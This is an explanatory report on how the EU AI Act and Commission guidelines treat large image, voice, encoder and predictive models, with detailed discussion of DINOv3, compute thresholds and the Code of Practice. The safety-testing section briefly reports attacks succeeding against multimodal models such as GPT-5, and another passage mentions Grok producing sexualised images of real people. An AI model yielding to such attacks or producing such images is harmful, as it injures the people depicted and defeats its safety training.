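# Regulating large AI models that are not language models: image, voice and predictive systems

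## What is a large model that is not a language model?

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these values through training, in which they run the model on data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. The best-known large models are language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which learn to continue text. Other large models produce pictures and video, transcribe speech, imitate voices, identify what is in a photograph, rank posts and films, forecast the weather, or estimate from a person's records how likely they are to fall ill or miss a loan payment. Some of these models are very widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

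Several governments now have rules specifically for large models. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which legislators revised during negotiations in response to the release of ChatGPT. Whether such rules also cover an image generator or a fraud detector depends on a few terms that lawyers, engineers and journalists use in different senses.

### The main families

Engineers usually sort models by modality, the kind of data that a model takes in or puts out.

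| Family | Example | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | GPT-Image-2.6 (OpenAI) | Text prompts, images, sketches | Still images and short looping animations |
| Text-to-video | Veo (Google) | A text description or a still image | A short video clip with sound |
| Speech recognition | Whisper (OpenAI) | Recorded speech | A written transcript |
| Speech synthesis and voice cloning | Eleven v3 (ElevenLabs) | Text and a sample of a voice | Speech in that voice |
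| Vision encoders | DINOv3 (Meta) | An image | Lists of numbers that describe the image and each small patch of it |
| Recommenders | The ranking models behind YouTube | A viewer's history and a pool of videos | An ordered list |
| Tabular, transaction or health records | TabPFN (Prior Labs) | A table in which some rows have a known outcome | A predicted outcome for the other rows |
| Weather models | AIFS (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) | The current state of the atmosphere | A global forecast for the days ahead |
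| Biological sequence models | Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | A stretch of DNA | A score for how plausible the stretch is, or new DNA |

Many of the models in these rows use language or resemble language models. Whisper writes text, and the newest OpenAI image models work from text prompts as well as from pictures and sketches, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of DNA much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Chatbots that accept photographs, in turn, contain a vision encoder. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) took the encoder (about 0.67 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5-VL chatbot models and tested it without the rest of the model, alongside other encoders, on detecting a photo or mask held up to a face-recognition camera. So "not a language model"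 fits a model whose main job is something other than continuing text, even if it takes in or produces a lot of text.

### Pretraining without labels

Vision models used to start, usually, from supervised training. People labelled photographs (cat, truck, teapot), and the developer adjusted the model until its answers matched the labels. The standard starting point was ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Labelling is slow, and *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) says developers turned to a different method, self-supervision, because labelled collections were limited in size and variety.

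Self-supervision takes the answers from the data itself, so nobody has to write labels. With text, the developer hides a word and trains the model to fill it in. Meta's DINO family of vision models learns from crops of images instead. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version. At each training step, the software cuts ten crops out of an image, two large and eight small, and passes them through two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". It then adjusts the student so that its output for one crop comes closer to the teacher's output for another crop of the same image, a method that *PoseBench* (2026) describes as common to the DINO models. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier ones, so it holds no outside knowledge.

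The sum that training minimizes has two more terms. One pushes the student's output to match the teacher's for patches hidden from the student. The other, with a weight of only 0.1, spreads apart the outputs for different images, because a network that gave the same output for every image would match its teacher perfectly but be useless. Meta ran a million of these training steps, with 4,096 images in each.

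The network is trained without labels such as "cat". To produce similar outputs for a crop of a cat's ear and a crop of the whole animal, it has to capture what the two share, and comparatively little about lighting or position. Once trained, it turns any image into a list of 4,096 numbers, with another such list for each small patch, and images with similar content get similar lists. Someone who wants to identify birds or measure trees can start from those numbers and needs far fewer labelled examples than they would to train a model from scratch. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation for language models in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*: filling in missing words forces the model to build an internal representation, which is then useful for tasks it wasn't trained to do. They leave open whether that representation amounts to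 meaning.

A developer can fine-tune such a pretrained model, which means continuing its training on new data so that its parameters shift towards the new task. The developer can instead freeze the model, keeping its parameters unchanged, and train only an add-on that turns the model's lists of numbers into an answer.

Making one model work well across many tasks takes extra work. In the DINOv3 training runs, scores on classifying whole images kept rising, but scores on labelling individual pixels began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Meta's team had to add a correction that keeps the pattern of similarities between image patches close to that of an earlier, better snapshot of the same network.

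### One frozen encoder, many tasks

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters. Its main training set holds 1.689 billion images, which Meta selected automatically from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues then tested the model, with its parameters fixed, on tasks with little in common.

| Task | Measure | Frozen DINOv3 | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
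| Finding objects in photographs | Average precision | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | Overlap with human labels, % | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Judging depth from one photograph (ETH3D test) | Relative error, lower is better | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Naming plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) | Accuracy, % | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Matching photographs to museum artworks | Average precision | 55.4 | 44.6 |
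| Following objects through a video | Combined region and outline score | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| Recognising actions that depend on motion | Accuracy, % | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Mapping crops, trees, cattle and solar panels from above | Mean overlap, % | 75.9 | 72.9 |

These figures are all Meta's own, and they only partly support its claim that a frozen encoder beats specialised systems. DINOv3 leads by only a tenth of a point in finding objects and has no lead in pixel labelling. The add-ons can also be large. Species recognition needed a single linear layer, but the pixel-labelling score depends on an add-on of 927 million parameters, and with a linear layer alone it drops to 55.9. It matters more that the rivals in the first three rows had all retrained their encoders for the task, while DINOv3 stayed the same in every row.

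Meta chose part of the training data to cover concepts relevant to later uses, by searching for images that resembled those in selected datasets. In a shorter trial run, species accuracy was 87.0% with the curated mixture and 70.1% with the raw image pool.

Outside researchers have since tested how well DINOv3 generalises to medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated three of the smaller models with their weights frozen. On chest CT scans the best of them scored 0.798, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CT-CLIP, a model built for such scans but trained on only about 50,000 samples, scored 0.731. At detecting the spread of breast cancer on pathology slides, the small DINOv3 model scored 0.840, no better than an older general-purpose network (0.842) and well below a specialist pathology model (0.965). On electron-microscope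 images of neurons its error rates were about ten times those of classic methods. It also did very badly at outlining tumours in PET scans, which record metabolic activity rather than shape. Larger versions did not reliably do better.

Results were better in one surgical study. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) reused DINOv3 to recognise the stages of an eye operation on video, and the two larger versions it tested beat a supervised baseline on all five splits of the data.

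The best-documented practical use is forestry. Meta's *Mapping the World's Forests with Greater Precision* (2026) presents worldwide maps of tree height, which the company made with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research body. The fit between predicted and measured heights (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.53 in the previous version to 0.86. Two facts weaken this as evidence of generality. The encoder was a separate DINOv3 model that Meta had pretrained on satellite images, so it reused the training method developed on web photographs but not the parameters. The team had also enlarged and cleaned the set of height measurements.

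### Three distinctions that often merge

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many products. How that test applies to images, voices and predictions is a separate legal question. A task-specific model does one defined job. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, uses the example of a lending model: it has fixed inputs and predicts only whether the applicant will repay, and it is hard to imagine anyone using it to give medical advice or draft emails.

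Models also differ in what they produce. Generative models produce new content such as text, images or sound, while predictive models produce a score, class, ranking or forecast. Policy writing often merges this distinction with the one between general-purpose and task-specific models. Wang and colleagues do so openly, treating "task-specific" and "predictive" as near-synonyms and contrasting both with "general-purpose" and "generative". They concede in a footnote that BERT, an early Google language model, does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it learns by self-supervision but does not write fluent text.

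DINOv3 is even harder to place. It generates nothing, and what people build on it mostly classifies and measures, yet it counts as general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' main criterion, which is self-supervised training with no particular task in view. A model can also generate content for a narrow purpose, as when a railway adapts a speech model to read out station announcements in one voice. Self-supervision alone does not make a model general-purpose, since a weather model learns from past weather without human labels but is built to forecast weather.

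The remaining distinction is between a model and a system. A model becomes useful only when someone combines it with an interface, other software, and perhaps sensors and filters. The combination is the system. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 is a model (strictly two, Flare and Sunburst). ChatGPT is a system in which people use it, and another company can use the same models through OpenAI's programming interface to build a quite different product. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the fine-tuning is for. Legal duties could therefore fall on at least two parties, who may never have been in contact.

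### What a rule can attach to

A regulator can base a legal duty on the amount of computation used to train a model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The largest DINOv3 model uses about 3.55 trillion FLOP to process one image of 256 by 256 pixels. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in all of training. People often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a machine. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Its attraction is that a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do.

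A count of computation still has to specify which work it includes. Pretraining the largest DINOv3 model took 61,440 processor-hours, while Siméoni and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the whole project took 9 million. Larger models are also not always more capable. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a contest entry on labelling outdoor scenes, a self-supervised encoder with 840 million parameters scored 74.68% and a supervised one with 3 billion scored 66.05%. The two also differ in architecture, so the gap is not all due to the training method.

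Compute thresholds usually belong to model-level rules, which put duties on whoever develops or supplies a model, regardless of how others later use it. Use-level rules depend on what an AI system is for, such as hiring or credit. Wang and colleagues favour use-level rules. They argue that applications of a general-purpose model share little except technical properties such as size and compute, and that rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

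The medical tests of DINOv3 partly support them. A hospital could not have learned from documents about the model's parameters, training data and compute that it copes with CT scans but fails on PET scans; someone had to test it on each. A model-level rule limited to general-purpose models also would not cover the lending model, even though a wrong score from it can get someone refused a loan.

A use-level rule has the opposite gap. It would cover a diagnostic tool built on a frozen encoder but place no duty on the company that trained the encoder, even if a flaw in the encoder affected dozens of products whose makers cannot see the training data or repair the parameters. It also depends on a list of uses, which may be incomplete. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025), the company's announcement of the model, reports that the World Resources Institute's analysis of satellite images supports automating climate-finance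 payments to small local groups. A mistaken tree measurement could then delay a payment, but a legislator thinking of banks and employers might well leave this use off the list. A model with one task and an unlisted use, such as a film recommender, can fall outside both kinds of rule unless another law, for example one on online platforms, covers it.

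## Why do language models get more attention from regulators?

European legislators turned their attention to language models late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and organised it around what each AI system is for. The uses that worried it most mainly involved other kinds of model. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a revision from that November, bans social scoring and most police use of live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. It also sets disclosure rules for software that reads emotions and for software that generates or manipulates images, audio or video, but not for software that does the same with text.

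Language models now get more attention in the specific sense that the EU's model-level rules centre on them. There are four competing explanations: ChatGPT arrived halfway through the drafting of the AI Act, the most serious hazards come from systems that reason and write code, safety researchers mostly write tests for text, and older laws already cover other kinds of AI.

### How the EU's model rules came about

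The first proposal for general-purpose AI was to exempt its sellers from duties under the Act. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body of national ministers that legislates together with the European Parliament), proposed a text stating that a general-purpose AI system has no intended purpose. Whoever built the system into, say, a recruitment tool would carry the duties instead. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, or explanatory paragraph, which gives as examples image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation.

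After France took over the chair, it reversed the policy on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) kept the same seven functions, of which only question answering and translation are mainly about text. But it put duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that others *might* use in a high-risk product. The provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, give users information about the system, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to write technical documentation and keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The duties covered pretrained models that a customer would fine-tune later, as well as open-source releases. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. So was any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did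 so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

Under these rules, Meta would probably have had to meet the full set of duties for its image encoder, DINOv3, unless it had ruled out medical and other high-risk uses. Image recognition is first on the list of functions, medical-device makers can build on the encoder, and making it free to download would not have exempted Meta.

A joint paper by trade associations, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, objected to the French text, calling it a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective. By the end of the year the Council had softened the text so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. A later implementing act, a detailed rule adopted under the main law, would set out how they applied. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), a lawyers'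 note on this version, still used speech recognition software and image recognition that someone might build into live face recognition as its examples of general-purpose AI. National ambassadors had approved the text unanimously on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU (2022), twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The European Parliament adopted its own position that June, dropping the earlier list of functions and aiming its duties at "foundation models", which are trained on broad data at scale and designed for generality. Several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged this approach in the autumn. In a set of commentaries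 on AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues write that the Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, the Council wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct, and the Commission wanted heavier duties only for the most capable models.

On 28 November 2023 the Council's presidency circulated a text merging the positions. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) applies the duties to general-purpose AI models, an approach the presidency described as "technology-neutral". A model would be presumed to pose systemic risk if its training had used more than 10^26 FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Providers of general-purpose models would also have to make synthetic text, images, audio and video detectable as artificial.

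Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) set the compute threshold at 10^25 and dropped the business-user trigger, though its definition of systemic risk still included reach. It also moved the duty to mark synthetic content out of the chapter on models. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The enacted chapter on general-purpose models, Chapter V, keeps the 10^25 threshold, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

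The release of ChatGPT can't explain why the EU regulates general-purpose AI at all, because the Council's negotiators had already agreed to do so. The test for which models are covered changed afterwards. In 2022 a speech recogniser qualified because speech recognition was a listed function. The final definition requires a model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude a model that only transcribes speech, however much compute was used to train it. The models that lost coverage were mostly recognition models. Image generators remained covered, and the December 2023 draft gives large generative models as the typical example, whether they produce text, audio, images or video.

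It is less clear that ChatGPT alone caused these systems to be removed. Industry had criticised the broad version months earlier, and a narrower one might have emerged anyway. The breadth of the 2022 list also reflected when it was written. Gstrein and colleagues explain that adapting one pretrained network to many tasks became common in computer vision during the 2010s before spreading to text and speech, so drafters in 2021 had good reason to think of image recognition first.

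### The hazards in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks under broad headings, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

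Of the four risks, loss of control is the easiest to assess for models that aren't language models. It requires a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on the world, whereas a transcriber or a credit scorer returns one output and stops. An image model might process visual input for such a system, but the danger would then come from whatever does the planning. Cyber offence, at least in the sense of the December 2023 draft, means finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which takes a system that can read and write code. An intruder can use a cloned voice to persuade an employee to give up a password, but this is closer to ordinary fraud.

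CBRN risk is not limited to language models. The usual fear about chatbots is that one might guide a novice through making a weapon, and an image or voice model would add little to that danger. But Evo 2, a biological sequence model, writes new DNA, and the drafters of December 2023 counted weapon design among the things that a model might make easier. Whether current sequence models raise that risk in practice is an empirical question. A model trained only on DNA could well fail the EU's test of generality.

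Harmful manipulation can clearly involve images and voices. A fake recording of a candidate, or of a company's finance director, works because people trust what they see and hear. Recommenders choose which messages millions of people see, even though they don't generate any. For manipulation, then, the Code's list gives no reason to treat these models more lightly than language models.

The list also gives less prominence to some harms that legislators had mentioned alongside the four it specifies. The draft recital of December 2023 includes bias, discrimination and threats to privacy in the same sentence as weapons and cyberattacks, and the enacted Act keeps that passage. In the Code, these harms fall under the broad headings. None of the four specified risks obviously covers the sexualised images of real people that users made with xAI's Grok in January 2026.

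Part of the reason is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Lenhart and colleagues point out that ordinary decision algorithms have caused discrimination, errors and manipulative interface design for decades, and that people argued during the drafting of the Code over whether such harms count as "specific" when a general-purpose model causes them. On the strict reading, even a very large harm can fall outside the definition because older software also causes it.

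The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter preferred the strict reading. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers. The models they give as examples, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all language models. They worried that the 10^25 threshold would soon catch hundreds of models and asked the Commission to limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier. The list is therefore good evidence of what experts fear from the most advanced models but poor evidence that other models are safer, since the definition of systemic risk had excluded most of them before anyone drew up the list.

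### What the tests cover

Regulators also need ways to test models, and these are further along for text. The December 2023 draft asks providers of systemic-risk models for evaluations under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a text-only safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. For image generators, the consortium had only an internal pilot set of 774 prompts. It also piloted a test of models that answer questions about pictures, covering four hazard categories. In that test, commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time and open ones up to 14%, and some open systems appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

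Safety training also seems to favor text. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that can produce both text and images, on three tasks with text output and four with image output. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time on text tasks and 32.97% on image tasks. GPT-5 was one of two extreme cases, but most models in the comparison were safer in text on average. The paper attributes this to researchers having studied text safety more. The tasks differ in other ways too, so some of the gap could come from the prompts.

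Researchers have done less safety work on audio than on images. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents a filter for harmful text, images, video and audio, calls audio guardrails "largely unexplored" and reports results on two audio safety benchmarks. One of the older filters in its comparison marked every image-only sample as safe. None of the existing benchmarks compared in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) included harmful requests split between audio and visual inputs. Its own 23,328 test cases cover 24 combinations of modalities, and the tested models' defences weakened sharply as the combinations became more complex.

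Most of these tests are for language models that can also process images or audio. There are fewer for models that only generate pictures, video or sound, though the number is growing. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), for example, is a safety benchmark for systems that generate video with sound. None of these papers counts benchmarks or policy documents across the whole field, so they support the claim that there is less coverage outside text but don't show how much less.

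The shortage of tests for other kinds of models is probably more an effect of the attention to language models than a cause of it, because researchers tend to test what the public and legislators already worry about. The shortage can still reinforce the difference, since an authority that has to judge by state-of-the-art evaluations will find more of them for text. But it cannot explain why predictive models get less attention. The output of a tumour detector or a credit scorer can be checked against a right answer, at least after the fact, and the medical studies of DINOv3 show how directly outsiders can measure a model's errors.

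### Whether older law already covers the rest

While the Council was settling its position on the EU's AI Act, the employers' federation BusinessEurope argued that product-safety law already regulated many of the areas on the Act's high-risk list, and that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach.

This argument counts against model-level rules for chatbots as much as for other systems, so it can't by itself explain why language models ended up with more of them. The explanation also requires that older law fit predictive and recognition systems better than it fits chatbots. That claim has some merit. Lenders, employers and makers of medical devices had regulators long before 2021, and most of the Act's substantive provisions concern high-risk uses, as Gstrein and colleagues note. If attention is measured by articles of the law, credit scoring and face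 recognition have received plenty.

For now, the protection is weaker in practice. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Product and lending law also binds the company that sells the device or makes the loan, not whoever trained the model it uses. The French text of 2022 would have required the model's supplier to give that company the information it needed to comply.

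### The case for treating language differently

The Commission defends its focus on language models in its guidelines, which Lenhart and colleagues quote. It argues that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities."

A rule on how a model is used works only if someone can name the use in advance and a law-abiding company is responsible for it. A lending model meets both conditions. A chatbot has too many uses to list, and when someone uses one for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, there is no respectable deployer to regulate, so the developer is often the only party that can prevent the harm. These harms are also the hardest to undo. Regulators have few staff. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the model rules, to have 100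 people working on safety. Spreading even that many people over every large vision and speech model would leave less scrutiny for the models whose mistakes matter most.

That is a strong argument for the top tier of duties and for leaving the lending model to credit law, but it does not fully justify the present line. Someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner is not a law-abiding deployer either, so the argument about the missing deployer also applies to image and voice generators. The harm in each case is smaller, which is a reason to place lighter duties on their developers but hardly a reason to exempt them.

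Reasoning ability is irrelevant to the duties that stopped applying to speech recognisers and vision encoders when the definition changed. Those duties were mostly about documentation, data quality and accuracy, and a device maker needs to know what data an encoder was trained on whether or not it can hold a conversation. The difference in treatment here looks much more like a by-product of events in 2023 than a judgement about risk. The business-user trigger is a similar case. It would have covered a modest image generator that thousands of firms relied on. Negotiators dropped it within days at the end of the talks, although the hazards had not changed.

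The Commission could partly narrow this gap without new legislation. Lenhart and colleagues observe that the guidelines are far easier to revise than the Act. An encoder that serves dozens of tasks arguably already meets the statutory definition. The Commission has much less room to include a model that only transcribes speech, because the Act itself requires that a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

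## When does the EU treat an image, voice or predictive model as general-purpose?

A large model that turns text into pictures or video usually counts as a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Models that only transcribe speech or only read text aloud do not count, and almost no predictive models do. These answers come from the AI Act's definition, two recitals that explain it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give a rough test for applying it. A developer whose model falls outside the definition has no duties under Chapter V of the Act, no matter how much compute went into the model or how many people use it.

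### The definition and its recitals

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or gives it away. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

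The EU's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention text, images or any other modality. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example ("including where"), so a model trained on human labels could also qualify. The definition contains no number and no list of tasks, so whoever applies it has to decide how many tasks make a wide range and when two tasks are distinct.

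Two recitals narrow this a little. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they create no duties. Under recital 98, which the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* quotes, a model is sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly generate content such as text, audio, images or video.

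A model can fit recital 98 but not recital 99, or the reverse. DINOv3, Meta's image encoder, closely matches the wording of recital 98, because it has far more than a billion parameters and Meta trained it without labels. But it generates no content, so recital 99 does not support the argument that the Act covers it. A music generator clearly produces audio, as recital 99 describes, but may be too small to fit recital 98.

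### The Commission's test

The Commission concluded that it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, and that developers needed something simple to check. Its "indicative criterion" for a general-purpose model is that training used more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The first part puts recital 98 into a single number. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission approximates it as

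C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this formula a language model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

To choose the threshold, the Commission looked at eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Seven were language models and one was an image generator. The Commission estimated the image generator's training compute at roughly 10^23 FLOP, based on 200,000 processor-hours on chips that averaged about half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. The threshold for image and video models therefore rests on one example. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality.

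A model that meets both parts of the criterion may still fall outside the definition if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or can't perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it is nonetheless general and widely capable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

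The version that the AI Office put out for consultation in April 2025 drew the line differently.

| | Consultation draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| Output | Text or images | Text or speech, text-to-image, text-to-video |
| Effect of meeting the criterion | A presumption that the developer can rebut | An indication, with exceptions |
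| Model trained only on speech | General-purpose if benchmarks show it matches text models | Can meet the criterion directly |
| Model trained only on code | Given as an example of a model out of scope | Code counts as text; the example is gone |
| Model with none of the listed outputs | General-purpose if about as general and capable as models that generate text or images | General-purpose "exceptionally" |

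The Commission raised the threshold because universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the draft's reference models purely for research, and it decided that the Act should not cover models of that kind. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, also notes the move from a rebuttable presumption to an indicative criterion. That change matters less because the guidelines are not binding in either form. For models other than text models, the final version requires ten times as much compute as the draft but also accepts speech and video as outputs.

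The guidelines, dated 18 July 2025, have probably not changed since. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law-firm update, dates them 18 July 2026, but the firm most likely mistyped the year. The Commission's own page still gave the 2025 date in May 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, still links to the guidelines and marks no change to the article. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also reports that the July amendments left the rules on general-purpose models on their original timetable.

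### Eight exclusions

The Commission gives one example of a model in scope, a language model trained on a broad range of text, and nine examples of models out of scope. One of the nine is a small language model trained with 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^23. The other eight are out of scope even though each was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Model built only to | Output that counts towards the criterion | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission? |
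|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Text | Yes |
| Read text aloud | Speech | Yes |
| Raise the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Compose music from prompts and lyrics | Sung words | Yes |
| Produce sound effects | Speech, of poor quality | Yes |
| Play chess or video games | None | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | None | No |

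The chess and weather models don't meet the criterion because of what they output, and their narrowness supports the same result. The other six meet the criterion but fall under the exception, because each can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. These exclusions are conditional. The developer of a speech model that transcribes, translates and answers spoken questions couldn't rely on the transcription example, because the model doesn't match it.

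The two image-repair examples don't fit the Commission's wording of the criterion. A model that sharpens a blurry photograph does not turn text into an image, so it should fail the criterion at the first step. The Commission counts it as passing because it "can generate images", which looks like a leftover from the draft, where any image output was enough. The inconsistency makes no practical difference, since the model is out of scope either way.

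### Text-to-image in, text-to-speech out

The Commission favours language because, in its view, no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. This is hard to dispute as a generalisation about current models. A chatbot can summarise a contract, write a program and plan a trip, while an image generator can only produce images.

But this reason would exclude image generators too, and the Commission admits that models generating images or video typically have a narrower range of capabilities than language models. It still includes them because they can generate many kinds of visual output, and this flexibility can "readily accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks", a phrase from recital 99. That recital names audio alongside images and video, so the Commission needs a reason why a wide range of sounds counts for less than a wide range of pictures.

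Text-to-speech is arguably a narrower task than image generation, although the Commission doesn't make this argument. A speech model does the same thing whether it reads out a novel, a train announcement or a medical leaflet, because the user supplies the words. An image generator given "a lighthouse in a storm" has to supply most of the content itself, including what the lighthouse looks like, where the light falls and how the waves behave, which takes broader knowledge of the world.

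This answer doesn't work for music. A music generator that takes the prompt "a slow waltz for a film about a lighthouse" also supplies most of the content, and it can produce film scores, advertising jingles, dance tracks and lullabies. It's hard to find a principle that counts those as one task but counts logos, diagrams, portraits and product mock-ups as many. People probably use images for more practical purposes than music, but that doesn't show that image models perform a wider range of tasks, because the definition treats the range of tasks and the variety of downstream systems as separate conditions.

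The problem arises because the definition doesn't explain how to count tasks. The Commission describes the speech model's task as "generating speech from text". An image model described the same way, as trained specifically to generate images from text, would also have one task. Equally, the speech model could be said to have several tasks, such as narrating audiobooks, dubbing films and giving a voice to someone who has lost theirs.

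An image generator is more clearly general-purpose if it does more than follow a text prompt, as OpenAI's newest models do. A model that edits photographs, combines several pictures into one and animates a drawing performs distinct tasks by almost any count. A plain text-to-image model is a less clear case, and its developer could try to use the exception, though the Commission gives no example of an image generator that qualifies for it.

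### Predictive models and encoders with many uses

Most predictive models, such as lending models and tumour detectors, fail the test on two counts, because they produce none of the listed outputs and each does only one job. The same is true of the models that rank videos on a platform, even though they may affect more people than most chatbots do.

The Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market even when a company only uses it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A platform's ranking model therefore falls outside Chapter V because it performs one task, not because the platform never sells it. If the platform built its ranking on a large language model instead, Chapter V would cover the language model.

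Encoders are the most difficult case because one network, such as DINOv3, can serve many tasks without being changed. DINOv3's pretraining took 61,440 processor-hours. If Meta used Nvidia H100s, the chip in one of the Commission's worked examples, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP under the Commission's hardware formula, assuming 50% utilisation, as the Commission does. This is just over the 10^23 threshold, but the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be on either side. The 9 million hours that the whole project took are irrelevant here, because only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards the threshold.

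DINOv3 does not meet the output criterion, whatever its exact training compute, because it turns images into lists of numbers. Anyone who wanted to bring it under Chapter V would have to argue that it is an exception.

The best argument for treating an encoder such as DINOv3 as general-purpose is that it fits the wording of the definition. It is general by the standard of recital 98, it serves very different tasks, and other companies can build on it. But an encoder does not strictly perform any of these tasks, since someone has to train an add-on, sometimes a very large one, to interpret its output. The definition also requires a model to perform tasks "competently", and DINOv3 did very badly on some kinds of medical scan.

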